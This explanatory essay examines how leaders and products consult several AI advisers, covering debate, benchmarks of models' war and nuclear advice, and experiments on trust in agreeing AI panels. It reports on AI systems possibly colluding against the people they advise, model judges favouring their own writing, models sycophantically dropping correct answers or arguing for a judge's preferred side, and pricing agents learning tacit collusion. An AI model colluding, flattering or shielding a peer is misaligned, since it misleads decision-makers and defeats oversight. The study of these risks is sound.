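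Debate between models helps a judge when the debaters' own views are correct, because the honest side then has an advantage. If both models hold the same false belief, the wrong side has the advantage instead. Such shared false beliefs would not be rare, since language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Assigning the sides still has one benefit in such a case, because one model has to argue for the answer that neither would have chosen. If the models could pick their own answers, both would give the same wrong one and the judge would hear no debate. But an assigned side helps only if whoever wrote the question included the right answer among the options. Two models debating whether to enlarge a factory or close it may never mention renting it out. They may also both accept a wrong sales forecast, since the side that would gain by questioning it may not think to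 do so.

Two systems can also oppose each other on one question but share a bias on another. Suppose companies train their models to please users, and users like confident plans. Two such models may give a manager strong arguments for different plans while both understate the chance that every plan fails. On the chance of failure, they resemble Generals A and B.

### Drexler's case against expecting collusion

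Advisers with shared leanings can mislead a decision-maker without coordinating. Some writers fear that advanced AI systems would go further and collude against the people they advise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that playing such systems off against each other would stop working once they could reason about each other well enough to coordinate. They could then act like one agent, and the decision-maker would again have a single dominant adviser.

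Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, disagrees. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and the essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he objects to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with plans of its own. Developers build many systems for many tasks. One can propose designs for a bridge, another can look for weaknesses, and a third can estimate their cost. None of these tasks requires a goal that lasts beyond the job or any concern for what happens to the other systems.

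Drexler also thinks that collusion is fragile. To hide a flaw in a bridge, every system that could report the flaw has to keep quiet, and a single honest report spoils the attempt. The people in charge can make agreement harder still:

- They can use systems with different training, knowledge and abilities.
- They can limit what the systems tell each other and what they remember from one job to the next.
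- They can reward a critic for finding real flaws, whoever made them.

Drexler's conditions resemble the ones that kept the two generals honest when the king questioned them separately. They also give a decision-maker something to do, whereas Yudkowsky mainly argues that the method will eventually fail. Nobody can yet directly test Yudkowsky's claim, which is about systems far beyond human ability. Drexler's claim is about how people will choose to build and use AI, and they may not choose as he recommends. Companies, for example, prefer assistants that remember earlier work and share files because they are more useful.

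Evidence from markets suggests that competition can't be taken for granted. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted pricing software.

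These programs interacted repeatedly, had access to each other's prices and all profited from keeping prices high. Drexler would remove those conditions, so the results support his list and show what happens when people ignore it. Advisers who see one another's answers every day on the same company's business would be more like the petrol stations than like Drexler's separate specialists.

Other findings suggest that models may go easy on each other even without a shared incentive. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that models acting as judges tended to rate their own writing above that of others, especially when they were better at recognising it. A critic built from the same model as the adviser might therefore be lenient. In 2025 Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield found that models discussing a question often abandoned correct answers for another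 model's wrong one. These models had probably learned to be agreeable, which makes a model a poor opponent even if it has no intent to deceive.

Drexler's point that one honest report is enough depends on how much the critics' blind spots overlap. Suppose each of five critics finds 60% of the flaws in the plans it reads. If they miss flaws independently, at least one of them will find 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Now suppose that none of them can find a fifth of the flaws, because their training had the same gap, and that each finds 75% of the rest. Each still finds 60% overall, but together they find only about 80%. Someone reading their reports can't tell whether the critics missed the other flaws or colluded to hide them. He could learn more by adding a few known flaws to some of the plans and counting how many the critics report.

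## Leaders and officials who consult several AI systems

Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in the summer of 2025 that he used two AI systems, ChatGPT from the American company OpenAI and Le Chat from the French company Mistral. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) dates the interview to 3 August. Kristersson said he used AI quite often, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion", and would ask what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He did not say that he made the two systems argue with each other.

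In *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, Min (2025) reports that critics objected that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on inaccurate answers and that OpenAI might train later models on sensitive state information. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, told the newspaper Aftonbladet that no security-sensitive information went into the systems and that Kristersson used them more as a "sounding board".

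In his first question, Kristersson asks for facts that his staff can check. In his second, he uses the system as a devil's advocate, which is useful if everyone around him agrees. But Samuelsson's assurance that the systems never see secret information also means they can't find mistakes in secret reports. Kristersson also didn't say whether he put the same question to both services. If he used them for different things, neither gave him a second opinion on the other's answers.

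### Other governments

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, also used ChatGPT. New Scientist revealed in 2025 that he had asked it why British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. In 2024 the European Commission gave its staff an experimental tool, GPT@EC, for drafting and summarising documents. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that the whole US federal workforce could have ChatGPT for a year for a nominal $1.

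Defence ministries have bought AI from several companies at once. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini, and soon said it would add xAI's models.

These announcements show that officials can consult several systems, but not that anyone compares the answers before deciding. Most evidence about the advice these systems would give officials on war and diplomacy comes from tests.

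### Advice to countries in a crisis

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. A quarter of the scenarios were about escalation, and the rest were about intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept that the matter is settled or send troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different real countries into the same scenarios to produce 66,473 questions.

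The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, recommended force most often. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more cautious. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but usually chose to threaten force when that was an option. Models from the same company could also differ. When there were three options, the small version of Llama 3.1 chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the large one.

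A British prime minister's choice of models would therefore have mattered a great deal. When choosing between force and no force, Gemini, Qwen2 and the small Llama each recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. A majority vote of those three would often have favoured an attack that GPT-4o and Claude would have advised against.

All the models also shared some leanings. They recommended cooperation in more than 75% of cases for each of the five main countries in the study. They generally advised more force for the United States and Britain than for Russia and China. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports the same pattern for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the researchers tested later, and adds France to the countries that received more hawkish advice. The difference remained when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that applied to all five countries.

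These questions have no agreed right answers, so a leaning is not necessarily an error. Countries with different armies and allies may have good reasons to act differently. But if a British official found that three models all favoured force, he would need to know that they might have been more cautious if he had called his country Russia. He could find out by asking again with the country names changed.

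All seven original models are now old. The tests that follow used newer ones, though their developers have since released newer models again.

### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Some scenarios tested an alliance, and others involved a struggle over resources, fear of a first strike or the survival of a regime.

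1. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. Both sides' actions took effect together. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

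At least one side launched limited (tactical) nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

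Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents made its already extreme choices worse.

The models also responded differently to deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have caused part of the change. Still, a leader who trusted GPT-5.2 as a cautious adviser might get very different advice after mentioning a deadline.

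None of the three models chose any of the eight options that gave ground, even a minimal concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. Alexander George warned that an unpopular option may have no advocate. In this case, a leader who consulted all three models could have heard arguments for several degrees of pressure but none for a compromise.

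However, the models were playing leaders who could win or lose, not advising one. In some scenarios, they were also told that backing down would cost them allies, or that an opportunity might not come again. A person given the same instructions might have avoided concessions too. Payne cites a separate study by Lamparth and others that did compare models with national security experts, in a crisis between the United States and China. It found the models significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues cite another wargame in which using AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

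### One model, three kinds of question

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a board game, when it could destroy its opponent without any risk of retaliation. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win. The country was losing badly in one version, level in another and winning comfortably in the third, where a strike was unnecessary.

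Five models recommended a launch in nearly every condition. They included GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, from the two companies whose services Kristersson used. Both recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every version. Anthropic's models and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied more. When the strike was unnecessary and the question was in English, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53%.

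A majority vote would not have helped much. Four of the nine models always launched in this condition, so only one of the other five had to launch to make a majority. If the models' choices were independent, the majority would have favoured the unnecessary strike about 94% of the time.

Changing the language sometimes helped more than changing the model. Claude Sonnet launched the unnecessary strike 40% of the time in English and 0% in Japanese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13%. The five models that nearly always launched did so in every language. In another experiment, with the question in English, Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

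The third test used more realistic questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave 151 scenarios to eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. About half the scenarios were about whether a nuclear-armed country should escalate. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. The lowest rate was for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and the highest was for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it also chose not to escalate at all more often than any other model.

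GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests. It recommended a nuclear launch almost every time in Touchent's board game, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's simulation, and recommended nuclear use at most 1.9% of the time in the CSIS scenarios. These tests are too different to compare exactly, but the way people posed the question seems to have affected the advice at least as much as the choice of model did.

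Early figures from the CSIS nuclear study were more alarming. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the two presidents met in May 2026, reported that DeepSeek, one of seven models compared, recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more willing than others to recommend that countries acquire them. The August paper, which covered eight models, supports neither finding, and no two models in it differed significantly on whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

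### Disagreement that comes from chance

Jensen and colleagues also used the nuclear benchmark to test whether a model would give consistent answers, asking every question five times with the options in a different random order each time. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one answer from each of two models is difficult to interpret. Suppose both would recommend a blockade 60% of the time and talks 40% of the time. A minister who asks each of them once will hear different advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the models have the same leaning. If he asks three such models, all of them will agree 28% of the time, also by chance. He would have to ask each model several times to find out whether they really differ.

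The eight models in this study also differed from one another. Of the 28 possible pairs, 27 differed significantly on escalation, compared with ten on arms control and five on preventing other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. A leader therefore can't assume that two models that disagreed about a blockade will also disagree about a treaty.

Variety also doesn't guarantee that any of the advice is good. In August 2026 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflicts and political transitions, published *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, a test of six AI systems on real cases from Mexico, Sudan and Syria. ChatGPT scored highest, with 47 out of 100, and Mistral lowest, with 30.2. None reached the pass mark of 50, though the average had risen from 26.7 to 37.1 in a year. These scores depend on IFIT's idea of good advice, and they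 don't show whether all six systems failed in the same ways.

### When several AI advisers agree

People tend to trust advisers who agree, and that trust is sometimes justified. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants gave an initial answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer.

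The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, each right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote their explanations. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. Three advisers also helped on the dating task but made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

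Agreement among the AIs had a large effect. Participants who began with the right income prediction kept it 60% of the time when two of the three AIs were wrong and the third dissented, but only 21% of the time when all three were wrong.

That does not prove people trusted the panel too much. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time. Someone who follows a unanimous panel will sometimes give up a correct answer but will usually benefit.

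*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives better evidence that people overvalue agreement. The experimenters showed participants separate results that one AI system produced from different kinds of data. They set the system's combined advice to be right 75% of the time whether those results agreed or conflicted, yet participants followed it more often when the results agreed. Because the results came from a single system, the size of the effect may differ for models from separate companies. But those models often share mistakes, so a leader who treats their agreement as independent confirmation could make the same error.

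### Whether disagreement makes people check

One dissenting AI helped people keep their own correct answers, as a single sincere dissenter can in a human group. With five advisers, a four-to-one split improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but a three-to-two split did not significantly improve it on any of them.

Part of this difference is statistical. When equally reliable advisers err independently, and each side had an even chance beforehand, the majority's chance of being right depends only on its margin. In this case, where each adviser is right 70% of the time, a majority that leads by three votes, whether three to none or four to one, is right about 93% of the time. A majority that leads by one vote is right 70% of the time, so a three-to-two split is no more informative than a single adviser. But people did benefit from two-to-one splits, which have the same margin, so Tsuchiya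 and Baba may be right that five conflicting explanations also confused them.

A second opinion can also make people too suspicious of an AI's advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation with a second opinion from a person or another AI. People who always received a second opinion followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. The effects depended on how often the two opinions agreed, not on whether the second came from a person or an AI.

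None of this shows that disagreement makes people look for new evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants could only reread a short profile and the AIs' explanations, and the rules barred other AI tools. A minister who sees two models disagree can ask the embassy, but whether he does probably depends on how much time he has and how much he already likes one of the answers.

### Finding the answer one wanted

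A leader who consults several advisers can take the answer he prefers. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which people gave too much weight to their own estimates and too little to other people's. They also note that people like to pick the opinion they think is best, but rarely do better than they would by averaging the opinions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions or values match their own to different degrees. It cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

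Consulting more models makes it easier for a leader who wants to approve a bad plan to find support for it. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of endorsing the plan. If the models err independently, the chance that at least one will endorse it is 1 − 0.7³ = 66% with three models and 83% with five. He can also ask one model repeatedly until its answer changes. He would be better protected if he committed beforehand to following the majority, because a majority of three would endorse the plan only 22% of the time.

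A leader may also reveal which answer he wants. Language models told about a judge's opinion have tended to argue for the side the judge seemed to prefer, so a prime minister who asks several of them why his tax plan is right could get several sets of reasons and mistake them for independent support. Kristersson's question about thinking the complete opposite is better in this respect because it asks for the case against him.

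### Products that consult several models

Users can now compare models without opening several chat windows. TeamAI, which Tsuchiya and Baba mention, sends one question to several models and shows the answers side by side. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a feature called Model Council in February 2026, and AI News describes how it works in *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

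1. The user types a question.
2. Perplexity sends it to three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0.
3. A further model, the synthesizer, compares their answers and resolves the differences where it can.
4. The user gets one combined answer, which also points out where the models agreed and disagreed.

According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), Perplexity built Model Council because its own data showed that different models did best at different tasks, which made it hard for users to know which one to choose. That is a good reason to offer several models, but the synthesizer still has to judge which one is best for the task. If one of the three is much better and the synthesizer doesn't detect this, it may favour an answer because the two weaker models agree on it.

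The launch text on Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* page advertises "a higher-confidence answer". Users may well feel more confident, since people respond to agreement even when it carries no information. Whether that added confidence is justified depends on how often Model Council's combined answers are right and how much the three models' errors overlap.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published LLM Council, a free program in which several models answer a question and then rank each other's answers without seeing which model wrote which. One model then writes the final reply. Hiding the names should reduce favouritism, though a model may still recognise its own style.

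### Who manages the debate

When a leader consults several AI systems, he, his staff or a piece of software has to do the work of Alexander George's custodian-manager.

The first task is to frame the question. Suppose a foreign power has seized a tanker, and an aide asks three models whether the navy should escort the remaining ships or the government should impose sanctions. The models may argue well about escorts and sanctions without mentioning that the tanker's owner is willing to pay a fine. Model Council sends the user's question to all three models, so all three may miss an option that the question leaves out.

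An aide could borrow some checks from the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, changing the order of the options, varying the countries and checking whether the list leaves out an answer that the models would otherwise give. They reran some questions with "None of the above" added. An aide could instead ask each model what the options are before telling it which ones the minister is considering.

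A user who sees the answers side by side also has to read them closely to notice disagreements. In Model Council, the synthesizer processes the answers first and selects which differences to mention and which to resolve. If the user reads only the combined answer, the synthesizer is a dominant adviser, even though three other models contributed. George had the same objection to a White House staff that screened everything the president read. The synthesizer is also a language model, so it may miss a mistake that all three answers contain.

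A summary of AI advice could set out the competing versions, as Robert Cutler's papers for Eisenhower did. If two models recommend an escort because they predict that the foreign navy will back down, and the third predicts that it may not, the minister needs to know that the advice depends on this prediction. A summary reporting only that most models recommend an escort would leave this out.

In many offices an aide will probably choose the models, word the question and write the summary. A prime minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether the aide asked once or kept asking until he got an answer he liked. The office can guard against this by saving every question and reply word for word, which is much easier than recording ministers' informal conversations. A second official could then reword the question and see whether the advice changes.

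Unlike George's custodian-manager, a program that merges three answers based on the same briefing does not look for new information. In the tanker case, someone still has to call the owner to find out whether he would pay.
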